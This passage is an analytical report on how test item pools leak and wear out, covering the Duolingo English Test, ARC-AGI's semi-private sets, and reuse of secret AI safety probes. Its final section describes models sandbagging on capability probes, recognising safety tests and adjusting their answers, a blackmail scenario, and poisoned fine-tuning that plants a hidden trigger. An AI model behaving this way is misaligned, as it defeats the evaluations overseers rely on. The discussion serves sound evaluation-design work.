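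If an agency retires items only after a set number of uses, rarely shown items can stay in the bank for many years, and stolen lists of them remain useful for just as long. The agency can prevent this by also setting an age limit, which removes questions whose content is out of date as well.

An agency can also retire an item because its difficulty has drifted or because someone has found it on a website. Zara recommends responding differently to a compromised item depending on whether it inflates scores or barely affects them. In a long test, an agency might leave a single leaked item in place until the next change of pool, but it can't wait if it finds 30 at once.

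Instead of retiring an item, the agency can rest it and bring it back later, although this doesn't help against thieves who keep lists. It can rewrite the item so that the memorised answer is wrong, but the new version may be harder or easier, so it needs a new trial. It can also turn the item into practice material, as GMAC did with old GMAT questions, or publish it. Publishing the item removes the cheats' advantage by giving everyone the question, but the agency can never use it as a secret item again.

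### How many new items a bank needs

Suppose a test has E examinees a year and each sees L items. The agency then shows items E × L times a year. If it retires each item after U uses, the number of new items it needs each year to keep the bank the same size is

E × L / U

The size of the bank, N, doesn't appear in this formula. A larger bank makes each item last longer, on average N × U / (E × L) years, but the agency still uses up items at the same rate.

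The Duolingo English Test shows how large these numbers can get. Duolingo, the language-learning company, sells it mainly for university admission. People take it at home, at any hour of any day, and it lasts about an hour. Naismith, Cardwell and colleagues (2025), in *Duolingo English Test*, the company's technical manual, count 467,174 certified tests in the year to June 2025. They also give the number of questions of each type in a test. Taking the highest number for each type, the formula gives these annual requirements for two illustrative limits on use:

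| Question type | Questions per test | New items a year if U = 1,000 | New items a year if U = 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deciding whether a word is real | 18 | 8,400 | 1,700 |
| Completing a word in context | 9 | 4,200 | 840 |
| Restoring damaged words in a paragraph | 6 | 2,800 | 560 |
| Interactive reading | 2 | 930 | 190 |

With the limit at 1,000, these four types alone would need about 16,000 new items a year. At the $1,500 to $2,500 per item that Gierl and Lai cite, they would cost $25 million to $41 million. (A single word should cost much less to write than a medical question, but a reading passage with several tasks may not.)

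The real requirement could be higher, because test sessions that Duolingo refused to certify also showed people questions. And if half of new items fail their trial, as in the US government's survey of school achievement, the agency has to write twice as many. An age limit can matter more than the limit on uses, U. A bank of 10,000 real-or-fake words with a two-year age limit needs 5,000 new words a year, even if U is 5,000.

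### Letting new items count immediately

Duolingo keeps up with this demand by having language models write many of the questions. Naismith and colleagues explain that once staff have designed a question type and refined the prompt, a model can quickly produce hundreds or thousands of items. Software then screens the items for errors and offensive language, experts edit them and check facts, and two or three other reviewers look for unfairness to particular groups. Human review therefore limits how fast the bank can grow.

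A trial would normally come next. Duolingo says it has added tens of thousands of vocabulary items without one, and that they counted towards scores straight away, though at reduced weight. *S2A3* (Sharpnack, Tsigler and colleagues, 2026) describes the method, in which a statistical model predicts each new item's difficulty and discrimination from features such as how common the word is. The prediction is a range of plausible values, which narrows as people answer the item.

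To choose the next question, the program does the following for every available item:

1. Draw a difficulty and a discrimination at random from the item's plausible range.
2. Calculate the information, r, that the item would provide with those values, averaged over the examinee's plausible abilities.
3. Raise r to a power, β, and multiply the result by the item's weight, w.

It then picks an item at random, with probability proportional to w × r^β. When the weights are equal, every item has the same chance if β is 0. An item that is twice as informative as another is twice as likely to be picked if β is 1, and 32 times as likely if β is 5. The weights work like Sympson-Hetter control parameters, and Duolingo sets them by simulation.

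The random draw in the first step, called *Thompson sampling*, helps the program learn about new items. A new item has a wide range of plausible discrimination values, so the program sometimes draws a high one by chance and chooses the item. Test takers' answers then show whether the item discriminates well enough to be chosen again.

The scoring also allows for uncertainty. Suppose an item has a discrimination of 2 and no guessing. If its difficulty is known to be 0, an examinee at θ = 1 has an 88% chance of a right answer and one at θ = −1 has a 12% chance, so a right answer is about seven times as likely from the stronger examinee. If the difficulty is equally likely to be −1.5 or 1.5, those chances average 63% and 37%. A right answer is now only 1.7 times as likely from the stronger examinee, so it moves the score much less.

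In 100,000 simulated tests, the random draws made almost no difference to accuracy. Estimated and true abilities correlated at 0.83 to 0.90 with or without them. But Sharpnack and colleagues drew the simulated items' true properties from the ranges their model had predicted. The simulation therefore shows that the method works if the predictions are sound, but it does not test how well they describe new items that real people answer.

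Skipping the trial removes one chance to steal an item before it counts toward scores, but a leak in the item's first weeks of use can then distort its estimated difficulty, as a leak during a trial can.

### Measuring the health of the bank

von Davier, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Analytics for Quality Assurance for Item Pools (AQuAP)*, describe the dashboard that Duolingo uses to watch its bank and a wider set of measures that it is still adding. Five of these measures deal with how much of the bank the test uses. Sharpnack and colleagues' simulations provide some values:

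| Measure | Threshold | Value in simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Effective bank size | At least 20 for high-stakes tests | 595 |
| Adjusted effective bank size | None of its own | 294–302 |
| Maximum exposure | About 20% | 1.09–1.24% (target 1%) |
| Maximum conditional exposure | No general figure | 3.47–5.98% (target 10%) |
| Rarely administered fraction | Counts items shown at under 3% of the even-use rate | Not reported |

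*Effective bank size* is the number of items of one type in the bank divided by the number of that type in each test, or N/L. Von Davier and colleagues call values below 10 constrained and values above 50 robust. They interpret it as the number of complete tests the program can give before any item repeats, but this would be true only if the program used every item once before reusing any. With random selection, items repeat much sooner. In a bank of 360 items with 18 per test, the effective size is 20, yet two examinees have about a 61% chance of sharing at least one item.

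The *adjusted* size allows for uneven use. The program multiplies the effective size by

exp(H) / n

where n is the number of items and H is the entropy of their shares of use, a measure of how evenly use is spread. Take the earlier example of a 400-item pool and a 40-item test that draws evenly on only 100 of the items. The effective size is 10, the multiplier is a quarter, and the adjusted size is 2.5. Entropy is a little forgiving, however. In the other earlier example, where 150 items each went to 20% of examinees and 250 went to 4%, the adjusted size is about 7.5. The actual test overlap is 16%, the same as for an evenly used bank with an effective size of 6.25.

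Sharpnack and colleagues' figures for adjusted size make sense only as numbers of tests, although their definition, the size of a hypothetical bank, suggests numbers of items. With 595 items and 9 per test, the average exposure rate would be 1.5%, higher than the maximum they report. If 595 is a number of tests, the average is 1/595, or 0.17%, and the most popular item appears about seven times as often as the average one.

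*Maximum exposure* is the exposure rate of the most frequently shown item, and *maximum conditional exposure* is the highest rate for any item within any band of ability. At the highest simulated values, the chance that at least one of 18 examinees sees such an item is about 20% if they are chosen at random and 67% if they are all in the relevant band.

The *rarely administered fraction* is the share of items that hardly anyone sees. These items may be badly calibrated, unsuitable for the people who take the test, or just new, so von Davier and colleagues suggest that staff either bring them into regular use or consider retiring them. Sharpnack and colleagues use a cut-off of 0.1% of tests, which is about 20 times as high as von Davier and colleagues' cut-off if the average exposure rate is 0.17%, so the two fractions aren't comparable.

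Low exposure rates also slow monitoring. An average item, with an exposure rate of 0.17%, would appear in about 785 certified tests a year, so a moving window of 200 answers would take three months to fill. The most frequently used item, at 1.24%, would fill the window in under two weeks but reach a limit of 1,000 uses in about two months.

### What staff do with the measures

The published figures for exposure and adjusted size come from simulations, and von Davier and colleagues give no live values for comparison. They do report that the effective bank size typically dips when Duolingo releases a new version of the test and recovers as staff add items. A chart for the damaged-paragraph questions shows the effective size rising over several months. When it is low for one question type, staff can generate more of that type first.

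The company also averages the effective sizes of all question types into one figure, weighted by testing time. This average can hide a type with a small effective size. If a type that takes up 10% of testing time has an effective size of 5 and all the others have 100, the average is still about 90.

Naismith and colleagues describe weekly meetings at which assessment experts review exposure rates, changes in difficulty and response times, and any automatic warnings. They decide whether each warning is a false alarm and, if not, how urgent the problem is and how to fix it. A separate check identifies items that are harder for one group, such as speakers of a particular language, than for equally able people in other groups. Staff revise or retire an item if the difference is large and they can't justify it.

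Sharpnack and colleagues think the program can phase out some items without anyone deciding to retire them, because it selects an item less often when the answers separate strong from weak examinees poorly. A leak should weaken that separation, since weak examinees who know the answer also get it right. But if the item already has 2,000 honest answers, the first 100 dishonest ones will barely change its estimated discrimination, so staff still need to look at recent answers separately.

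### Duolingo's claims and outside criticism

Nearly all the evidence about this bank comes from Duolingo, which profits if universities trust the test. Some of its public claims are stronger than its research supports. Duolingo says, in an account of how former spies tried to beat the test, that it is virtually impossible for leaked questions to give anyone an advantage. This is nearly true if only a few people steal questions. If the bank is equivalent to 300 tests' worth of evenly used items, 18 thieves with perfect memories would give a customer about 6% of the next test. But if 300 people, fewer than one in 1,000 of a year's examinees, posted their questions online, they would reveal 63% of the next test.

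That list would include about 3,400 real and fake words, and anyone who learned the real ones would improve their English. A list of writing and speaking prompts is more useful to a cheat, because a prompt is often short enough to remember exactly, and someone who knows it in advance can prepare a whole response. Duolingo counts open-ended questions among its protections against leaks, and they do prevent people from memorising a letter or a number as the answer.

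Wodzak (2021), an article in the trade paper EL Gazette, claims that you would have to take 1,000 tests to see a repeated question. That would match an effective bank size of 1,000 if the program never reused an item until it had shown all the others. If the program instead picked 18 words at random from 18,000 for each test, a person would probably see a repeat by the tenth test, unless the program withheld words they had already seen.

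Outside critics have focused on what the test measures. Cushing (2025), in *Testing Academic Language Proficiency*, compared it with the TOEFL and found the TOEFL's content and tasks more academic. Cushing argues that Duolingo's commitment to automatic question writing and scoring limits how well its test can represent academic English. ETS, which owns the TOEFL, published the report, so this evidence also comes from an interested party. But Naismith and colleagues themselves accept that, outside language tests, people rarely decide whether a word is real. Short, uniform questions are the cheapest to replace, which may push an agency towards questions that measure less of what universities care about.

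### New questions that look like old ones

Retiring an item does little good if its replacement is almost the same. Suppose a bank has 5,000 items that software generated from 50 templates, and each test uses 10. The effective bank size is 500, but for someone who has learned how to answer each template, it is only 5. None of Duolingo's bank measures would reveal this, because they are based on item counts and don't account for similarity between items.

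Duolingo's free practice test offers some evidence on how much this kind of familiarity helps. Its questions come from the same generation methods as the real test but from a separate pool, so people who practise learn the style of the questions without seeing live ones. Burstein, Cardwell and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring AI-Enabled Test Practice, Affect, and Test Outcomes in Language Assessment*, compared the scores of 25,969 people taking the official test for the first time:

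| Practice tests taken | Average official score (scale of 10 to 160) |
|---|---|
| None | 108.5 |
| 1 | 112.4 |
| 2–3 | 112.3 |
| 4–6 | 111.1 |
| 7 or more | 108.6 |

People who took one practice test scored about four points higher than those who took none. Judging by the reliability figures in the technical manual, that is a little under a fifth of a standard deviation, enough to move an average examinee from the 50th percentile to about the 57th. People who took more than one practice test scored no higher on average than those who took one, even though they had seen more examples of the templates. This suggests that familiarity with the templates may not be very valuable.

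The comparison is weak evidence, though, because people chose how much to practise. Those who took seven or more practice tests may have started with poorer English and improved enough through practice to match people who took none. Burstein and colleagues, who all work for Duolingo, acknowledge that heavy users may have been trying to improve their English or learn test-taking tricks. A better study would offer extra practice tests to a random half of candidates and compare official scores between the two halves.

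An agency can also look for the problem in its live data by introducing a few questions from entirely new templates and comparing each person's results on them with their results on new questions from old templates. People who have only learned the old templates should do worse on the new ones. Recalibrating the old templates wouldn't solve the problem, because the new difficulty estimates would reflect the average examinee's familiarity with them, and people who had never practised would still be at a disadvantage.

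## A secret test set for AI models: ARC-AGI

A commercial AI model usually runs on its developer's computers, so anyone testing it has to send every question there. This gives the tester less control than a school or licensing body, which can decide what its examinees bring into the room. The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that maintains a series of tests called ARC-AGI, has been sending secret questions to AI companies since June 2024.

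In each ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 puzzle, a model sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. ARC-AGI-3, which the foundation launched in March 2026, consists of small games whose rules and goals the model has to work out by playing.

### Three levels of secrecy

ARC Prize's *Official Testing Policy* divides the tasks by who may see them. Anyone can download the *public* tasks. Companies whose models the foundation tests receive the *semi-private* tasks through their APIs, which let outside programs send prompts to a model. Only a few trusted parties have access to the *private* tasks, which the foundation uses to score a competition. Competitors submit their programs, which run without internet access and so cannot send the questions out. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) calls this set "theoretically free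 from leakage".

The semi-private set exists because the competition rules exclude models like GPT-4o, which run only on company servers. Public tasks can't replace it because, as ARC Prize's *Introducing the ARC-AGI Public Leaderboard* points out, many language models had trained on data from GitHub, a site for sharing code, where the solutions to those tasks were available. *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (2026) gives the same warning about its own near-perfect scores on the 25 public ARC-AGI-3 games, since two of the models it tested were released after the games and may have been trained on them.

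In exam terms, every semi-private task has an exposure rate of 100%, because each model gets the whole set. ARC Prize's *Results* lists 38 entries from 14 developers for models released between 9 June and 20 November 2026, all with ARC-AGI-2 scores. If each developer had an independent 5% chance of keeping a copy, there would be a 51% chance that at least one did. But unlike Scoretop, which made money by selling GMAT questions to anyone, a company that kept the tasks would have no reason to share them with its rivals, so the leak would probably inflate only its own scores.

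### How the foundation protects the tasks

The main protection is a *zero data retention* agreement, in which a company promises not to store the prompts it receives. It resembles the confidentiality statement that GRE candidates signed, but is easier to honor because a company can delete a file, while an examinee can't choose to forget a question. The foundation also works with companies to prevent accidental storage, but its policy mentions no inspection of their systems. Unless the foundation uses technical methods to hide prompts from the company, it has to rely on the company's promise. It acknowledges that some tasks may leak over time, which is why it calls the set semi-private.

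The foundation also limits which models it tests, much as the College Board kept people with no apparent college plans out of the March 2016 SAT. To have its model tested, a company that sells access to it must earn more than $10 million a month. The foundation reasons that paying customers push such a company to build models that work in general, not just on a benchmark. That is plausible, but a company with many customers also gains the most from advertising a high score. When the maker of an open model doesn't offer an API, the foundation uses another company's. It could run these models on its own machines to avoid exposing the tasks, though that would be expensive for the largest ones.

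Companies may not use the test as a development tool. This rule serves the same purpose as a limit on retakes, because a company can use scores alone to tune its model to a secret set. Suppose a company tests ten equally good versions of a model, and scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of three points. On average, the highest score will be about 4.6 points above the versions' true level. However, the foundation itself tests one model repeatedly to compare settings. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports at least eight semi-private runs, at different levels of reasoning effort and with two kinds of supporting software. Each run cost more than $17,000, although the policy caps a run at $10,000.

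The foundation turns off web search during tests, much as a test centre bans phones. Its stated concern is that a model's queries could leak semi-private tasks to the web, though a search tool would also let the model look for answers.

Releasing a new version about once a year is equivalent to changing the item pool. So far, models have caught up with the tests faster than the foundation has replaced them. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the best verified score at the launch of ARC-AGI-3 in March as 0.51%. By early September, GPT-6 Astra had scored 99.9% with OpenAI software that preserves the model's reasoning from one move to the next. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the best score with the foundation's own, simpler software is 81.2%, and that the foundation plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027.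 The foundation still runs the two older tests on new models, which exposes those sets further.

Anyone who breaks the rules may lose their scores and be barred, possibly permanently. That maximum is harsher than the bans of three years or more that GMAC gave people who posted live questions. The foundation also promises to announce the outcome publicly. Some of those it punishes could be its own donors, because five AI companies agreed in 2025 to help pay for ARC-AGI-3. ARC Prize says that donations don't affect scoring, and it has recruited a panel of academics to review its general approach, though not every result.

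### Comparing public and semi-private scores

The foundation looks for leaks by comparing each model's scores on the public and semi-private tasks. Public tasks are easier to overfit, meaning a developer can tune a model to them without making it better at new ones. According to the policy, if the gap between the two scores narrows over time, the semi-private set may have become exposed or overfitted too.

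A second check applies to programs that outsiders submit. If the foundation selects one for verification, it runs the program on semi-private tasks and accepts the score only if it is close enough to the public one:

| Version | Set expected to give the higher score | Largest accepted difference |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | Public | 10 points |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Neither | 3 points |
| ARC-AGI-3 | Semi-private | 15 points |

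The two checks detect opposite faults. An unusually high public score suggests overfitting to the public tasks, while an unusually high semi-private score suggests a leak. The policy's warning sign is reversed for ARC-AGI-3, because its public games are harder than the semi-private ones and a leak would therefore widen the gap between the two scores.

A narrowing gap can also mean that models have improved. Suppose that, in the earlier model of test answers with no guessing and a discrimination of 1, public tasks have a difficulty of 0 and semi-private tasks have a difficulty of 0.5. An AI model with an ability of 0 solves 50% of the public tasks and 38% of the semi-private ones. At an ability of 3, it solves 95% and 92%. The gap shrinks from 12 points to 3 without any leak, because both scores are approaching 100%.

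A leak looks different at lower scores. If the weaker model had memorised a fifth of the semi-private tasks, it would solve about 50% of both sets, and its 12-point gap would disappear. The foundation could therefore check whether a model's gap is smaller than expected for its public score. But with only 120 tasks in each set, as in ARC-AGI-2, the difference between two scores near 50% has a standard error of about 6.5 points, so even losing the whole gap would be a change of less than two standard errors. And if a company had trained on both sets, both scores would rise and the gap might look normal.

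The first semi-private results show how little we can learn from one gap between public and semi-private scores. When the foundation introduced the set in 2024, a program that had won an earlier competition scored 39% on public tasks and 17% on semi-private ones, and the language model Claude 3.5 scored 21% and 14%. But a system that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had built on GPT-4o scored 42% and 43%. The semi-private tasks were new, so a leak is very unlikely to explain why this system did about as well on both sets. ARC Prize suggested that the differences between the sets might come from small samples, tasks that models had seen in training, solutions overfitted to public examples, or easier public tasks.

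The margin for ARC-AGI-2 is narrow for sets of this size. If a program had a true success rate of 75% on both sets and each task were an independent trial, its two scores would differ by more than three points about 59% of the time. Matching the sets for difficulty reduces this noise, but programs with no unfair advantage on the public tasks will still sometimes exceed the margin. *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (Land, 2026) reports 76.1% on public tasks and 72.9% on semi-private ones, just outside the current margin, though the foundation still listed the score. Land suggests the difference may have innocent causes, since OpenAI's connection was unstable during the semi-private run and its zero-retention mode doesn't let the model call tools. Zero-retention mode, which kept the tasks secret, may therefore have weakened the system being tested.

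The ARC-AGI-3 margin has the opposite problem, because a program that scores below 15% on both sets can't fail. GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's best model in July, scored 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% on the semi-private ones, according to Zeng and colleagues. Under the policy, the semi-private score is expected to be higher, but there are only 25 public games, so each is worth four points of the public score.

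A comparison within the secret set would be better evidence of a leak. The foundation could hold back some semi-private tasks for a year, then test a company's next model on these new tasks and on equally difficult old ones the company has already received. If the company had kept the old tasks, its model should do better on them than on the new ones, like an examinee who has bought a list of questions. Each test would use up some new tasks, because sending them to a company exposes them.

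### Overfitting without a leak

A secret test set can also lose value even if none of its tasks leak. In its review of the 2025 competition, ARC Prize (2025) describes Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think solving a puzzle given as a grid of numbers. The prompt didn't mention ARC or any colours, but the model referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta, which are the colours ARC uses. It had evidently learned a lot about ARC from public material. ARC Prize concluded that developers could overfit a model to the private tasks if these were too similar to the public ones. It believed this was happening with ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, though it couldn't tell whether developers intended it. An exam has the same weakness if its new questions are written from old templates.

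The foundation responded by making the public part of ARC-AGI-3 small and unrepresentative. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) explains that ARC-AGI-2 had about ten public tasks for every private one, whereas most ARC-AGI-3 games are hidden and share few mechanics with the public ones. The semi-private set alone has 55 games, according to ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3*. Someone who studies the public games therefore learns less about the hidden ones. But because the two sets differ more, a gap between their scores is also weaker evidence of a leak.

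Developers can still train models on games of the same general kind. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scored 1.5% on ARC-AGI-3 and its successor, Opus 5, scored 30.2%. The Decoder compares this with results on Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning, where Opus 5 improved much less. In one Witness game with common mechanics, Opus 5 stated the hidden rules before making a move. In another, which combined rules in a less familiar way, it did worse than Opus 4.8. Ning thinks the pattern fits training on this type of game, though Witness can't show what data Anthropic used. Greg Kamradt, ARC Prize's president, replied that the results don't rule out a broader improvement in reasoning. A second secret test from someone else is useful because a leak from ARC Prize's set wouldn't raise scores on it, but neither test can separate practice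 on similar games from general ability.

### The decision not to test Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 and required that data sent to the model be retained. This requirement conflicted with the foundation's main protection. The foundation declined to run its verified tests, according to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. The foundation said it would publish results if it could test the model without handing over the questions.

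This was stricter than the College Board's 2015 decision to reuse an SAT form in China after a warning that the form had leaked. The foundation was also in an easier position, since no student was waiting for a score. Leaving out a leading model made its leaderboard less complete and deprived Anthropic of a result to advertise, so both sides had a reason to settle. A company may keep prompts for good reasons, such as detecting misuse, so a refusal to delete them doesn't imply that it wants to train on the test.

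Outsiders could still try Fable 5 on public tasks. Zeng and colleagues used it with Opus 4.8 to score 99% on the public ARC-AGI-3 games. The foundation did not verify this score.

The two sides apparently reached an agreement later. By late November, ARC Prize listed Fable 5 at 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 89.2% on ARC-AGI-2, with no score for ARC-AGI-3. The list includes the model's release date, but not the test dates or the terms of the agreement. Since the foundation's policy still requires zero retention from every company it tests, Anthropic probably made an exception for the foundation. A newer version, Fable 5.2, has scores on all three tests.

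## Reusing a limited pool of secret AI safety probes

If an ARC-AGI task leaks, it will probably just make a leaderboard score misleading. A leak matters more when a test decides whether an AI model is safe to release, or whether a country is keeping an agreement about what its models may do. These tests use *safety probes*, prompts or tasks that check whether a model behaves safely or has a dangerous capability. Suppose a verifier has 400 good probes and must test every new model from the same few developers, some of them in a rival state. The *tested party*, meaning the developer or state whose model is being tested, can record every probe it receives.

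### Human leaks and AI leaks

Truong, Wang and colleagues argue in *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?* that leaks from human exams are relatively contained, because people have limited memories and are unlikely to memorise questions or spread them widely. But testing a model through an API sends the developer the full text of every prompt. They conclude that AI tests need even stricter secrecy than human exams, and cite the SAT as an exam that protects its questions.

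The SAT is a poor example because the College Board classed half its stock of test forms as compromised in 2013. Scoretop and India's guess paper also show how widely stolen questions can spread.

Truong and colleagues are right that one person can't remember much. But Kaplan needed only a small group to memorise 200 GRE questions, and the groups that recorded the LSAT with cameras didn't have to remember anything.

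The claim about AI is better supported. A company whose model is tested receives every probe word for word, so it doesn't need to recruit anyone to steal them. It can also add the probes to its own training data, and such a leak is harder to discover because it doesn't involve finding customers. People who sell stolen exam questions do have to find customers, so they leave websites and chat groups that investigators can read.

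As with the ARC-AGI tasks, a leak may reach only one developer. In Zara's terms, sending a probe to a developer exposes it, but the probe is compromised only if the developer keeps it and its models learn from it. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) warn in *Double Blind Evals* that even a developer that has promised not to store prompts could accidentally include them in its training data.

### Test questions in training data

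*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (November 2026) measures how much of a test a model can memorize. The researchers studied four *base models*, which have been trained to continue text but not yet to act as assistants. They gave each model some solved examples and a question from one of 20 benchmarks, then let it keep writing after it had answered. Some models then wrote out other questions from the same benchmark. The researchers counted a question as leaked only if it wasn't in the prompt and the model reproduced all of it, including any answer options and the reference answer.

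Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 96% of HumanEval, a set of programming problems, including a typing error in one of them. It also reproduced 85% of OpenBookQA, a set of science questions. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base reproduced 9% of HumanEval and none of OpenBookQA. When the researchers marked every leaked question wrong, ERNIE's average score fell by 16.6 points, which moved it from first to last of the four models, while DeepSeek's fell by 1.5. This adjustment probably exaggerates ERNIE's gain from the leaked questions, because it would have solved some of them anyway. But the adjustment may also miss some gains, because a model can benefit from a question in its training data even if it can't reproduce it.

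The results show how completely a model can retain test questions that get into its training data. All 20 benchmarks are public, so the results are not evidence that any company has kept secret prompts.

The researchers also looked at grading rules in Terminal-Bench, where hidden tests check an AI agent's work on each task. On 9 of 63 tasks, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro stated rules that appeared only in those tests, compared with 1 for its predecessor. For a piece of choral music, it gave the four vocal ranges that the tests required. A good model might guess standard vocal ranges, and tests that an agent can't see aren't necessarily secret from its developer. Still, a verifier should protect its grading rules as carefully as its probes, since a developer could train a model to satisfy the rules alone.

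### How fast the pool runs out

Suppose the verifier draws 40 of its 400 probes at random for each test, and a tested party records them all. The chance that a given test leaves out a given probe is 90%, so after n tests the party has seen a share of 1 − 0.9^n of the pool. This is the harvesting formula for exams, except that one developer submitting five models does the work of five thieves with perfect memories. If two parties take the same number of tests and share their records, the share becomes 1 − 0.81^n:

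| Tests taken by each party | Share of pool seen by one party | Known probes in its next 40 | Share seen by two parties together | Known probes in the next 40 if they share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 4 | 19% | 8 |
| 5 | 41% | 16 | 65% | 26 |
| 10 | 65% | 26 | 88% | 35 |
| 20 | 88% | 35 | 99% | 39 |

The resulting scores would look like steady progress. Suppose a developer's models always misbehave on 20% of new probes but never on probes the developer has recorded. The first model would fail 20% of the test, the sixth about 12%, and the eleventh about 7%, even though the later models are no safer than the first.

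The verifier can avoid this by never sending the same probe to a party twice, but then that party's pool runs out after ten tests. The 14 developers on ARC Prize's list of results each release roughly six models a year. At that pace, 400 probes would last about 20 months.

Sharing weakens the no-repeat rule too. If the verifier draws probes in a different random order for each of two parties, and one party always takes its test just before the other, half the probes in the second party's fifth test will already be in the first party's records. Splitting the pool in two prevents this, but each party then uses up its 200 probes in five tests. It is better to test both parties at the same time with the same 40 probes, as on a traditional exam day. Neither can then help the other, and the pool still lasts for ten rounds.

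Shorter tests also make the pool last longer, but they miss more. If a model misbehaves on 5% of the situations the probes represent, it has a 13% chance of passing all 40 probes, 36% of passing 20 and 60% of passing 10. The verifier can put each probe to the model many times in one session, because the model doesn't remember its earlier answers. This uses up no extra probes and measures its response to each one more precisely, but it doesn't help with dangerous situations that none of the probes cover.

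### What a leaked probe gives away

The answer is usually the most valuable part of a stolen exam question, but the right response to a safety probe is often obvious. In one of Anthropic's tests, a model reads in a fictional company's emails that an engineer intends to shut it down and is having an affair. A developer would know without an answer key that the model shouldn't blackmail the engineer. From a leak, the developer learns which situations the verifier uses as tests and can train the model to behave well in those situations in particular.

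A developer may want its model to *sandbag*, or do badly on purpose, on probes for dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to help design a weapon. To do this, the model only needs to recognise the questions, not know the right answers. A verifier that looks for suspiciously good results, as exam agencies do, would miss it.

Knowing the answers to some probes would help a developer cheat. Verifiers also check whether a model refuses harmless requests that look harmful, such as a question about how to kill a process on a computer. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) compared 134 models on eight sets of safety questions. Models that did well on two of the sets of harmful requests tended to do badly on a set of harmless lookalikes, with correlations of about −0.7. Mixing harmful requests with lookalikes therefore makes partial leaks less useful,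 because a developer that trained its model to refuse anything resembling a leaked probe would probably lose points on the lookalikes unless it also knew which requests were harmless.

Models can sometimes recognise a test without having seen it before. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) reports that this awareness has already affected the results of behavioural tests. The Next Web's *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* describes a study in which Neo Research, a lab in Singapore, tested models on a version of Anthropic's published scenarios. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 recognised the test and adjusted its responses in 60% of cases, and Zhipu's GLM 5.1 did so in 39%. We can't tell from these figures whether the models had learned about these particular scenarios or simply found them artificial.

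The recorded talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* gives a reason to suspect that leaks are not the main cause of models' awareness that they are being tested. Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.5 became more likely to mention being tested as training went on, and ended up at about the same level as Claude Sonnet 4.5 despite a different training procedure. If this awareness arises in ordinary training, the verifier has to make the probes look like real use as well as keep them secret.

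### Training on probes that a party has seen

Learning the answer to one stolen exam question usually helps little with other questions. Training a model on some probes, however, can change how it behaves on others, though experiments have produced conflicting evidence about whether the change is real.

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic trained models on scenarios like its own tests, each of which gave the model a goal and an unethical way to achieve it. Training on about 10,000 examples of good behaviour reduced misbehaviour on the tests from 22% to 15%. Adding careful ethical reasoning to the examples reduced it to about 3%, and using more data reduced it to about 1%. However, this kind of training didn't reduce misbehaviour on a separate set of automated audits. Kutasov and colleagues call it risky because it makes problems harder to detect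 without removing many of them.

Anthropic used such training on a model it released, Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model's blackmail rate was near zero, but in situations unlike its training scenarios it misbehaved far more often than Opus 4.5, which had not trained on those scenarios. A verifier whose new probes resembled the leaked ones would have overestimated Sonnet 4.5's safety.

Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on conversations that looked less like the test, in which a *user* faces an ethical dilemma and the model gives advice. This matched the results of training on test-like scenarios with about one twenty-eighth as much data, and also improved the model's results on the audits. A developer could make its model safer by studying the leaked probes to find out what was wrong with the model, and then training it more broadly.

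OpenAI's results are also mixed. It found that training a model on beneficial traits, such as planning for what could go wrong, improved its behaviour on tests unlike the training data. But OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports that training a model on documents about well-behaved AI helped mainly on tests similar to those documents. On tasks where it had to act as an agent, the model did no better than one without the extra training.

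A model that behaves well on familiar tests can also behave badly elsewhere. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were fish dishes containing poison. The model gave no harmful answers to a set of ordinary questions. When the researchers changed a remark about being bored on a road trip to mention a fishing trip instead, 8.7% of its answers were harmful. In another experiment, they trained models on insecure code and then on up to 10,000 examples of helpful, honest conversation. The models passed the standard tests but still gave harmful answers when a prompt asked for the answer to be formatted as code.

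These experiments are small and artificial, and the researchers first trained the models to misbehave. But a developer that responds to a failed probe by training the model on good examples is doing something similar. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* adds that training on test-like scenarios might make a model better at recognising tests. If so, a leak could also make a verifier's unused probes less reliable.

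### Caps and rotation

A cap on probe use should count how many times the verifier has sent each probe to each tested party, not the share of examinees who have seen it, because a party can keep a permanent copy after one use. The verifier therefore needs a log like those testing programs use to avoid giving candidates the same items on a retake. Truong and colleagues describe a similar rule at Scale AI, a data company that excludes models from its private tests if they may already have received the prompts through an API.

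The verifier has to define a party broadly in the log. If a cloud company runs the model for its developer, the cloud company sees the probes too. If a government can order its companies to hand over their records, the verifier should treat those companies as one party.

Rotation works poorly for AI probes because a developer can save the prompts and use them immediately, and resting a probe for five years doesn't delete the saved copy. Timing still matters within a test. If the verifier sends its 40 probes over a month, the developer can adjust the model before the last ones arrive. Sending them all within a few hours leaves too little time for much retraining, although the developer could still add a filter that blocks similar prompts.

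### Monitoring with few examinees

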